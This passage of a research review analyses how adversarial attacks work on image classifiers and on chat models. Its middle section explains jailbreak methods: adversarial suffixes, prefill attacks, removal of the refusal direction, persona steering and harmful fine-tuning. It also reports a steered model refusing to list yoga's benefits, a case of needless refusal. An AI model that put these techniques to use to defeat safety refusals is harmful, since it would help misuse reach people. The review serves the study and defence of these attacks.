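Feature-space measurements do not show which pixel changes are effective. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) restricted DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest L2 perturbation, to chosen sets of pixel directions and measured the distance to the decision boundary within each set.

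The first test used artificial inputs with 100 dimensions. One direction separated the classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified them without error. The median distance to the boundary was 2.50 along the separating direction and 12.36 when the attacker could use any combination of the 99 noise directions. It rose to 102.0 when the attacker could use only three noise dimensions chosen at random. The network had become nearly insensitive to directions that carried no information about the class. Because the noise was equally strong in all directions, the difference of means and the Fisher direction coincide here, so the result supports both equally.

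The separating directions are unknown for real images, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in bands of spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine detail. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, while the margins on CIFAR-10 were more even. To test whether the data or the architecture caused this pattern, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The margins on MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped as well.

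They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting network became insensitive to high-frequency changes but lost only about 3% in accuracy on ordinary test images. But a network trained on ordinary images classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly. Because these experiments changed the data and observed the effect, they are better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. They show that networks learn boundaries that lie close to the data along informative directions. They do not show how the features moved, and a discriminant direction would be only one of the many directions in a frequency band.

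Adversarial training enlarged the margins most at high frequencies, even though the perturbations that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues recorded during CIFAR-10 training were mostly low-frequency. Small changes to the training data along some directions can move the boundary a long way along others. The effect can also be very local. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fine-tuned a network with adversarial versions of just 100 training images, the boundary moved away from those images but changed much less around 1,000 others.

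Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built an attack directly from class weights. They took a trained network, removed its activation functions and replaced max-pooling with averaging. What remains is a linear classifier with one weight vector u_i per class in pixel space. Their perturbation for class i is

δ_i = ε · sign(ū − u_i)

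where ū is the average weight vector of the other classes. The attacker adds the same δ_i to every image of class i, and computing it takes no training data.

With a budget of 10/255, this fooled five ImageNet networks on 34–52% of images. Gupta and colleagues give a rate of 8–10% for random perturbations, without naming the dataset. On VGG-16, one of the five networks, an attack that used the network's gradients at each image and aimed at the nearest class succeeded on 99.4% of images. Aiming at the average of the other classes instead lowered this only to 96.2%, but replacing each image's own gradients with those of the single linear network lowered it to 46.0%. In terms of the JJᵀ formula, the last-layer weights were the same throughout, and the large drop came from using one fixed J for all images. An attacker therefore needs J for the specific image, as well as a class direction in feature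 space, to find the best pixel perturbation.

Some of the perturbation is shared between images. On MNIST, Gupta and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations for different images lay mostly in a small subspace. A random vector from the subspace's five leading directions fooled the network 36% of the time on average, compared with 1.7% for an adversarially trained network. They also fitted flat surfaces to the boundaries between pairs of classes, and 38 of 81 fits were very close (R² of at least 0.9). After adversarial training, none was that close, so an attacker can no longer rely on one flat boundary and one direction for a whole class.

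### Interference between crowded concepts

Researchers have more recently studied why changing pixels so easily moves activations along the class directions. A network is in superposition when it represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one partly activates others, which is called interference. An attacker might exploit interference by making many small, seemingly irrelevant changes that add up along the class direction.

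Stevinson and colleagues began with an artificial task in which each input contains several numbers as evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the input linearly to m dimensions and reads k class scores from them. The right answer can be computed after any perturbation, so they could separate adversarial examples from inputs whose correct class had changed. Because J is a fixed matrix here, the best L2 perturbation for raising logit j above logit i is exactly in the direction Jᵀ(w_j − w_i). PGD found perturbations with an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction, compared with 0.00 for random directions. This is close to what calculus requires in a linear network, so it is a weak test of the hypothesis.

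Their interventions are more informative. When m equalled k, each class had its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged. Strong correlations in the training data led separately trained networks to arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and only 5% did.

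Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a bottleneck of m dimensions before the last layer of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. For an attack from class s to class t, they made two lists covering the remaining classes. One gives the overlap w_c·(w_t − w_s) for each such class c, computed from the weights alone. The other gives the first-order change in that class's logit under the actual perturbation. For an L2 gradient step, this change is proportional to w_c·JJᵀ(w_t − w_s). The two lists therefore agree if JJᵀ roughly preserves the geometry of the class weights, which makes their correlation a rare test of this condition in trained image networks. The results for CIFAR-10, under attacks with a budget of 2/255, were:

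| Dimensions before the last layer | Correlation between the two lists | Average absolute cosine between class weights | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.3% |

Attacks may still follow the weight difference despite the fall to 0.16. In a perfect ten-class simplex, any two class vectors have a cosine of −0.11, so each remaining class overlaps equally with w_t and w_s, and the first list is all zeros. The network with ten dimensions was probably close to this arrangement, which would leave almost no pattern to predict.

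Crowding among classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks of Su and colleagues had arranged ten classes in a simplex, where this kind of interference vanishes, and every targeted attack on them still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and they expect other causes to dominate in some networks. Superposition can also arise without a deliberate bottleneck. Increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

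Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks compress 100 concepts into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Sparser inputs led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from a dip where concepts paired up in opposite directions. Conversely, making the networks more robust through adversarial training lowered superposition and roughly halved average interference in the networks they compared.

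Gorton and Lewis have less direct evidence from a real network, because nobody can count the concepts in a ResNet-18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a few active directions at a time, and found smaller reconstruction errors on adversarially trained networks. They know of no explanation for this other than reduced superposition. However, the robust networks' activations may occupy fewer dimensions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct. Stevinson and colleagues found that fewer effective dimensions went with more interference, so smaller reconstruction errors could be a sign of more interference rather than less.

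### Perturbations that leave the data

Another account starts from the fact that realistic images fill a tiny part of pixel space. Researchers often model these images as lying near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. If input gradients are nearly perpendicular to this surface, an attack moves the image off it, into a region with no natural images of any class. This seems to contradict the idea that attacks move images towards another class.

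Tanay and Griffin's weakly regularised SVM shows the linear version of this pattern, since its weight vector was about 83 degrees from the difference of means. But a steep angle, like a positive cosine, should be compared with the value for a random direction. In n dimensions, a random direction has on average k/n of its squared length in a given k-dimensional subspace. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if the manifold had 30 dimensions, random noise would typically be at about 84 degrees to it.

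The two accounts are compatible, because one describes pixels and the other describes activations. The worked example from the previous section shows both if we treat the Fisher classifier's score, 2x₁ + 80x₂, as a one-dimensional activation. An attack of length 0.2 is 83 degrees from the difference of means and changes almost only x₂, in which the data hardly vary, so the input moves four standard deviations in that direction. The attack shifts the score by 16 towards the other class, which is four-fifths of the 20 between the scores of the two class means.

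Superposition is one reason to expect this in deep networks too. Stevinson and colleagues argue that natural images do not activate concepts in the combinations needed to exploit interference, so perturbations that exploit it should generally leave the manifold. This is an inference from their framework, and they did not measure distances from the manifold.

The accounts differ over causes. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* attributes vulnerability to incomplete training. Gradient descent learns more slowly along directions in which the data vary less. If the high-variance directions cannot separate the classes, robustness depends on the low-variance ones, and training may stop before the classifier has learned to use them properly. The analysis covers logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, and it supports using second-order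 optimisers, which correct for these differences in learning speed.

More complete training does not always improve robustness. In the worked example, logistic regression trained to convergence on unlimited data gives the Fisher classifier, which is more robust than the difference of means at an L2 budget of 0.05 but far less robust at 0.2. Fully learning the low-variance direction helps only when the gap between the classes in that direction is large compared with the attacker's budget.

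### How the Jacobian behaves during an attack

The JJᵀ formula raises the empirical questions of how unevenly J amplifies different directions and how much the gradient turns during the attack. The usual measure of unevenness is the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to a small one. *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox* (Sapenov and Sapenov, 2026) compares this number for clean and attacked inputs, but in text classifiers, and its abstract and slides disagree. The abstract reports lower condition numbers for attacked inputs at early layers. The slides show no difference at layers 1 to 9 and higher numbers at layer 12, with an average of 38.5 for attacked inputs and 20.2 for clean ones. Unless this discrepancy is resolved, the paper can't be used as evidence either way.

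Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured how much gradients turn during an attack. Durgule trained three versions of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each version, Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images and computed the cosine between the gradients at successive steps. This "gradient alignment" does not measure alignment with a discriminant direction.

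Durgule recorded the gradients during attacks with a budget of 0.1. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the network trained at 0.2, although the two were almost equally robust at that budget, with robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. When the attack budget was raised to 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, but the cosines come from the weaker attack and shouldn't be compared with these figures. The results at 0.1 are still evidence against using gradient alignment to rank networks by robustness, although they come from one small architecture on one dataset.

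The low cosine of 0.198, an angle of about 79 degrees, also limits the chain-rule argument. Each step changed a pixel by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a network like this, JJᵀ at the original image may predict where the features first move but not where they end up, so a test of the movement claim has to follow the features through the whole attack.

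## Whether attacks on language models act through the refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that makes a model comply anyway. The attacker changes tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of pixels. Tokens cannot change by small amounts, so no perturbation budget keeps a request's meaning fixed. Attacks range from gradient-guided searches over strings of tokens to prompts that people write by hand. Success is also less clear-cut than a wrong label, so researchers search the answer for stock refusal phrases or use another model to judge whether it is harmful.

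Harmful and harmless requests form two classes in a language model's activation space. As with images, an attack might work by moving an input towards the other class, in this case from harmful towards harmless. Researchers have tested this by editing a model's activations directly and recording how its answers change.

### Computing, removing and adding the direction

A language model has an activation vector for every token at every layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The computation at each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones.

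Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and at each of the fixed tokens that the chat format places after the instruction, they computed

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

where each μ is an average activation vector. This gave one candidate per layer and token. They tried the candidates on further instructions and kept the one whose removal did most to prevent refusal and whose addition did most to cause it, with little effect on other behaviour. The refusal direction is therefore a difference of means, but they selected it for its effect on behaviour and not for how well it separates the two classes.

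Let r̂ be r scaled to unit length, so that the projection of an activation vector x on the direction is r̂·x. Removing the direction means replacing x with x − (r̂·x)r̂ at every layer and token, and adding it means replacing x with x + r at every token of a single layer. In 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed the scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points.

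Removing the refusal direction did not always stop a model from refusing. Llama-2 70B without the direction complied with only 4.4% of requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, when it had its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and 62.9% when it had no system prompt. Something other than this direction can evidently sustain refusal in that model. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

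Papers define the refusal direction differently. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) groups prompts by whether the model refused them, rather than by whether they are harmful. The two groupings are identical if a model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. They differ when an attack succeeds, because the model then answers a harmful request. Studies of attacks can therefore reach different conclusions simply because they grouped the prompts differently.

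### The case for a shared mechanism

Someone who can only type prompts cannot edit activations, so ordinary attacks may not have the same effect. Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply, by appending it to 128 harmful requests for Qwen 1.8B. The cosine between the last token's activations and the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high. In the eight attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contribute most to the direction, the adversarial suffix also shifted attention from the request to the suffix.

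Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, propose that this is general. Their hypothesis is that very different attacks all suppress the "refusal feature", their name for the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions. They ran four attacks on 400 HarmBench requests against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. One attack uses gradients to search for a suffix, another has a second language model rewrite the request, another evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the last uses templates that people wrote. For each attack A, they kept the requests on which it succeeded and computed the average shift in the activations at the last token of the user's message:

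r_A = mean of h(A(x)) − mean of h(x)

If an attack suppresses the refusal direction, r_A should point along −r. At all but the earliest layers, the cosine between r_A and −r was well above a baseline obtained by regrouping the instructions at random.

A cosine above chance can still leave most of the shift unexplained. At a cosine of 0.5, the refusal direction accounts for a quarter of the shift's squared length. Averaging also hides how much individual requests differ from the mean, as it did in Su and colleagues' measurements on images. Yu and colleagues kept only successful attacks, so their data do not show whether failed attacks lower the projection just as much.

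Their second experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the projection directly. They reran the successful attack prompts, but reset the projection at each layer to its average for the original requests. The success rates of all four attacks fell sharply. However, the reset may do more than undo the attack, since adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless questions. Raising a low projection might therefore bring back refusals even if the attack worked in another way and lowered the projection only as a side effect.

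Yu and colleagues report that general test scores barely changed under the intervention. Llama-3-8B, for example, fell from 65.9 to 65.5 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. This would be evidence that the models were not refusing everything, but their table labels the altered models with the name of the opposite intervention, removal, so it is unclear which of the two they tested.

Yu and colleagues also compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions and found that, when taken from the last few layers, it was nearly as damaging as the worst of them. This is an easy test to pass, because in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B, the best of 99 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 with the most damaging direction overall. They also found attacks that the refusal direction does not account for. After they had trained Llama-3-8B to refuse with the direction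 removed, some suffixes still worked, often by getting the model to answer in another language or in slang.

### Separation, suppression and mediation

People often conflate three findings about the refusal direction. The first, separation, is that activations on harmful and harmless requests differ along this direction. The second, suppression, is that an attack lowers the activations' projection onto it, which is the movement claim applied to refusal. The third, mediation, is that this drop makes the model comply, which is the causal claim.

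A toy model with two activations shows that removing a direction can stop refusal even if lowering the projection onto it does not always do so. Suppose the first activation represents harmful content and the second triggers refusal, and both equal 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The difference of means is (1, 1). Removing this direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so the model complies, just as the chat models did. An attack that sets either activation alone to 0 halves the projection, but the model complies only when the second is set to 0. Resetting the projection after that attack gives (1.5, 0.5), which restores only half of the refusal signal.

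In this toy model, the refusal direction separates the classes perfectly, and removing it stops the model from refusing. However, a drop in the projection onto that direction does not determine whether an attack succeeds.

### Separation without control

Researchers often measure the separation between harmful and harmless prompts with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports each probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. The values were 0.946 to 0.976 for a group of aligned chat models and 0.907 to 0.944 for the three base models behind them, which had no alignment training. Most of the separation therefore exists before a model learns to refuse. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.834 to 0.846, so much of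 the separation may reflect topic and vocabulary.

The same study shows that prompts can remain separable after a model almost entirely stops refusing. The attack fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples, changing their weights rather than the prompt. The models then refused almost nothing, but probes trained on the original models still had AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank, so it doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount. The scores did shift, and with its original threshold the probe was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of 72 measurements. A high AUROC after an attack therefore doesn't rule out a large movement along the probe's direction.

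Linear separation is also common for distinctions unrelated to safety. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, studied 11 models, including the original GPT-2 from 2019. A linear classifier could perfectly separate abstracts from most pairs of the six scientific fields they compared. In chat models, it could also separate questions with an added sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning from the same questions without it. Some perfect separation is trivial, because a linear classifier can fit almost any labels when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Saglam and colleagues therefore excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts.

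The same caution applies to Fisher directions. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) fitted a Fisher direction v_l at every layer l of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They first blended the within-class covariance Σ_l with a multiple of the identity matrix, and used the result, S_l, in its place:

S_l = (1 − α)Σ_l + α(tr Σ_l / d)I

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr Σ_l is the total variance, and α lies between 0 and 1. As α rises from 0 to 1, v_l turns from the exact Fisher direction to the difference of means, much as the best linear classifier does when the attacker's budget grows. In this case, the blending is meant to keep the inverse stable when examples are few. Without it, Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector, which uses these directions, lost up to 27 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms.

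Directions fitted to different splits of the data had cosines above 0.97 with each other, so sampling noise does not explain them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between a harmful prompt's activations and v_l stayed near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily to about 0.4 or more by the last layer. For harmless prompts it stayed flat or fluctuated. The detector uses seven statistics of this curve. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, its F1 was between 92.1 and 98.4, depending on the model. Using differences of means instead of Fisher directions lowered F1 by only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

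The detector should have missed these adversarial prompts if they had moved the activations fully into the harmless class. The Fisher directions may pick up information that the attacks leave intact. Or many of the prompts may have failed to make these four models comply, which the detector's F1 would not show because it includes harmful prompts whether or not they succeed. Either way, the result shows only that the detector can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. To find out whether refusal depends on v_l, researchers would have to change the activations' projection onto it and see whether the model's answers change.

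### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The toy model's two activations have counterparts in real models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. They intervened on each and showed that the two are separable, and that the harmfulness signal can persist under jailbreaks that stop the model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix strongly suppressed their refusal direction, and they point out that this disagrees with Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The findings may differ because the two groups measured different signals.

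In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the autoencoder directions that affect refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, across seven categories of harm. Seven directions in Gemma and ten in Llama recurred in every category, while others were specific to subjects such as violence or drugs. Suppressing the shared directions produced more harmful answers than suppressing the specific ones, even within the specific directions' own category.

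The harm directions also affect the refusal directions. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm directions, the refusal directions dropped too, with a suppression rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random directions. The probability that the answer began with "I", as in "I cannot help", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. An attack could therefore make the request look harmless, which would lower both the harm and refusal signals, or it could block refusal alone.

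Yeo and colleagues conclude that adversarial prompts work by suppressing specific refusal directions. This agrees with the shared-mechanism hypothesis but does not test it independently, because at each layer they considered only the ten autoencoder directions closest in angle to the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions. They therefore could not have found a mechanism for compliance unrelated to that vector.

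### Several directions that control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, made a wider search. Instead of averaging activations, they used gradient descent to find vectors that satisfy three conditions. Adding the vector has to cause refusal of harmless requests, removing it has to cause compliance with harmful ones, and its removal must leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for whole cones of such vectors:

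r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0

The basis vectors b_i are perpendicular to each other, and every direction in the cone should control refusal. Tests on 256 directions sampled from each cone found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest sampled directions had much less effect on refusal as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

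Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, so a cone of refusal directions does not prove that refusal has several mechanisms. Removing one direction at an early layer changes the input to later layers, which may then produce less of the other. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in Gemma 2 2B between the difference-of-means direction and a refusal direction perpendicular to it. They therefore set the stricter condition that removing either direction must leave the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

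Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusal better than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once produced more compliance, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the difference of means. Removing several differences of means from different layers together brought no improvement. This is fairly good evidence for separate mechanisms, but the search used example answers from models steered with the difference of means, which may have limited the directions it could find.

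Attacks can also act on these other directions through the prompt. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that lower the projection on one of the independent directions, and these suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did. The search also rewarded compliance directly, so the experiment does not show how much of the success came from lowering the projection. The result still weakens the hypothesis that all attacks share one mechanism, because attacks that all reduce the projection on the difference of means may differ in how much they rely on other directions.

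*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, unclear questions and tasks the model cannot do. The directions differed and clustered by type, but steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Refusal can also fail at a later stage. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) added a vector for a compliant persona to activations at layer 20. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, but adding it reduced refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. More than half of the resulting answers were incoherent. Adding the refusal direction back at layers 22 and 24 raised refusals to 65.5%.

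Zhong and Li added the persona vector at layer 20, and removing it at the same layer restored refusals to 96.8%. They consider this their strongest evidence, but the removal mostly cancels their own intervention. Removing the vector at layer 22 is a more informative test. This restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. Both tests edit activations directly, so they do not show that any prompt has the same effect.

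### Compliance without a change in the prompt's activations

A prefill attack supplies the opening words of the model's own answer and lets the model continue. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a linear probe to detect harmful requests from the activations at the last token of the prompt, and then ran this attack on four small models:

| Model | Refusal rate on harmful requests, no attack | Refusal rate under prefill | Average harm score of requests the model answered |
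|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

Harmless requests had an average score of 0.055 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack was strong in larger models but left more refusals, 24% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 15% in a 14-billion-parameter model.

The high harm scores partly follow from the attack's design, as Kwon stresses. Activations at the prompt cannot depend on later tokens, so prefill leaves them unchanged. The scores do show that the models complied with requests that their own activations clearly represented as harmful. If Yu and colleagues had measured prefill at the last token of the user's message, the shift r_A would have been zero. Their four attacks all change the prompt, so the hypothesis of a shared mechanism could extend to prefill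 only if suppression happened at the tokens of the answer.

Kwon tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding the harm direction to the activations at the answer's tokens. Under attack, this raised refusals to 48% of 100 requests, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same length. With separate prompts for computing and testing the direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the direction over only the first half of the answer worked as well as adding it throughout, while adding it over only the second half resulted in 6% refusals. A weak signal along this direction early in the answer is therefore part of why the model complies, but more than half of the requests still succeeded after the signal was restored.

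Another of Kwon's experiments shows why such tests need controls. Replacing all the activations at the start of the answer with average activations from harmful prompts restored refusal completely. Using activations from harmless prompts did the same, so the effect came from disrupting the answer rather than from anything specific to harmful prompts. Yu and colleagues reset only one direction, which is far less disruptive, but they report no comparison with resetting a different direction.

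The harm signal influences the outcome when the attack is weaker. With a weakened prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered the other 29, and the probe's scores predicted which requests it would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. With the full-strength prefill, almost every request succeeded regardless of its score.

Kwon also blocked the early answer's attention to the supplied words. In a base model, this reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64%. The base model had no trained refusal to suppress, so much of the attack's effect seems to come from language models' ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began.

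## Training that pushes class features apart

The refusal experiments edited the activations of trained models. Defences for image classifiers instead try to arrange the activations during training, so that an attacker has to move them further. Several groups built defences on this idea from 2018 onwards, and a method from April 2026 returns to it. Each method changes the training loss to pull the features of a class together, push different classes apart, or both. Early papers reported large gains in robust accuracy, but several of these gains did not hold up against later attacks.

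Attacks seem more likely to change an image's label to that of a class with nearby features. In *MadNet*, Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019) ran an untargeted attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that labels often changed between classes whose average features were close, such as trucks and automobiles or dogs and cats. But trucks and automobiles also look alike, so turning one into the other may take a smaller change in pixels however the network arranges its features. This pattern therefore doesn't show that distance between features protects an image.

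### Fixed class centres

An ordinary network learns the weights of its last layer together with the feature map. In Max-Mahalanobis LDA, Pang and colleagues (2018) fix the last layer before training begins. Each class i gets a centre μ*_i in feature space. The centres all have the same length R and form a simplex, the arrangement that networks approach in neural collapse. The loss for an image x of class y is

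−log( exp(−½‖h(x) − μ*_y‖²) / Σ_i exp(−½‖h(x) − μ*_i‖²) )

This loss is cross-entropy in which each logit is minus half the squared distance from the feature to a class centre. Training changes only the feature map, and it lowers the loss by bringing each feature closer to its own class centre than to the others.

The choice of a simplex comes from their theorem about Gaussian classes of equal shape. After a change of coordinates that gives every direction a variance of 1, LDA places the boundary between two equally common classes midway between their means. If the means are a distance Δ apart, the expected distance from an example to this boundary is

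√(2/π) · exp(−Δ²/8) + ½Δ(1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2))

For well-separated classes, this is almost exactly Δ/2. Pang and colleagues take the smallest Δ/2 over all pairs of classes as the robustness of the classifier. They prove that if the C class means sum to zero and the longest has length R, this value is at most

R · √( C / (2(C − 1)) )

and that only a simplex reaches the limit. With ten classes and R = 10, the length they chose by cross-validation, the limit is about 7.5 standard deviations.

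The theorem compares arrangements of the means with R and the scatter held fixed. It also measures robustness as an average that includes examples already on the wrong side of the boundary, so the expected distance is still 0.8 when two classes coincide. A larger problem is that the theorem applies only in a space where the classes are Gaussian. Pang and colleagues accept that image classes are unlikely to be Gaussian in pixel space, so they apply the theorem to the features. They then state that robustness in feature space leads to robustness in input space, which the theorem does not cover.

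Their first results looked excellent. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to a range of width 1, and attacked it with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. At an L∞ budget of 0.04, the network's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean images was 92.0%, about a point lower than the ordinary network's. Pang and colleagues say people usually notice the noise at a budget of 0.05, and at 0.20 the network still classified 89.7% of attacked images correctly.

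That drop is suspiciously small, because a fivefold increase in the budget should help an attacker far more. Other attacks in the same paper did much better. A targeted version of BIM that aimed at the least likely class lowered accuracy to 70.0% at a budget of 0.04 and 31.2% at 0.20. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that causes a misclassification, succeeded on nearly every image. Its average distortion was 2.80 on a 255-step pixel scale, or about 0.011 on the scale of the BIM budgets. This was about four times the distortion needed for the ordinary network, but still small. C&W limits the total change rather than the largest change to any pixel, so its distortion is not strictly comparable with the BIM budgets, but BIM probably missed many adversarial examples within its budget.

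### Pulling features onto the centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, traced a weakness of the earlier method to its softmax. Because the centres all have the same length, the squared terms in the 2018 loss cancel, leaving ordinary cross-entropy with the weight vectors fixed at μ*_i and the biases at zero. This loss depends only on differences between logits, so it can keep falling as features move outwards past their own centre, and no term in it holds the features of a class together.

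The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss drops the softmax during training:

½‖h(x) − μ*_y‖²

The loss only pulls features towards fixed class centres, so the separation between classes comes entirely from where those centres are placed. An older method, the centre loss of Wen and colleagues (2016), also pulls features towards class centres but learns the centres during training. On its own, it would let the features and centres all shrink to zero, so it needs a cross-entropy term to keep the classes apart.

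Earlier theoretical work had suggested that robust classifiers need more training examples than ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues argue that pulling features of the same class together might serve the same purpose as adding examples, because each example then has more neighbours in feature space. In p dimensions, the density they derive is proportional to 1/loss^((p−1)/2), apart from a factor for how common each loss value is, so it rises very quickly near a class centre. However, they derive this density for clean training images, not attacked ones.

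They also adapted the attack to the defence. Their untargeted PGD raises the new loss directly, and their targeted PGD moves the features towards the centre of the target class. The results for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Targeted PGD, 10 steps | Targeted PGD, 50 steps | Untargeted PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 1% or less | 1% or less | 3.6% |
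| Cross-entropy with learned centres | 92.8% | 1% or less | 1% or less | 4.3% |
| Max-Mahalanobis LDA (2018) | 92.4% | 1% or less | 1% or less | 9.7% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, random centres | 92.3% | 43.5% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, simplex centres | 92.7% | 48.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial training with cross-entropy | 80.9% | 69.8% | 69.4% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial training with centre loss | 81.8% | 70.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% |

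The version with random centres still pulls each class's features towards a centre, but the centres are not evenly spaced. Under the 50-step untargeted attack, it gained 14.8 points over cross-entropy, and arranging the centres as a simplex added another 6.4, for a total of 21.2. Gathering each class tightly therefore seems to have mattered more than spreading the classes as widely as possible. When a network was also adversarially trained against untargeted attacks, the centre loss added only about one point.

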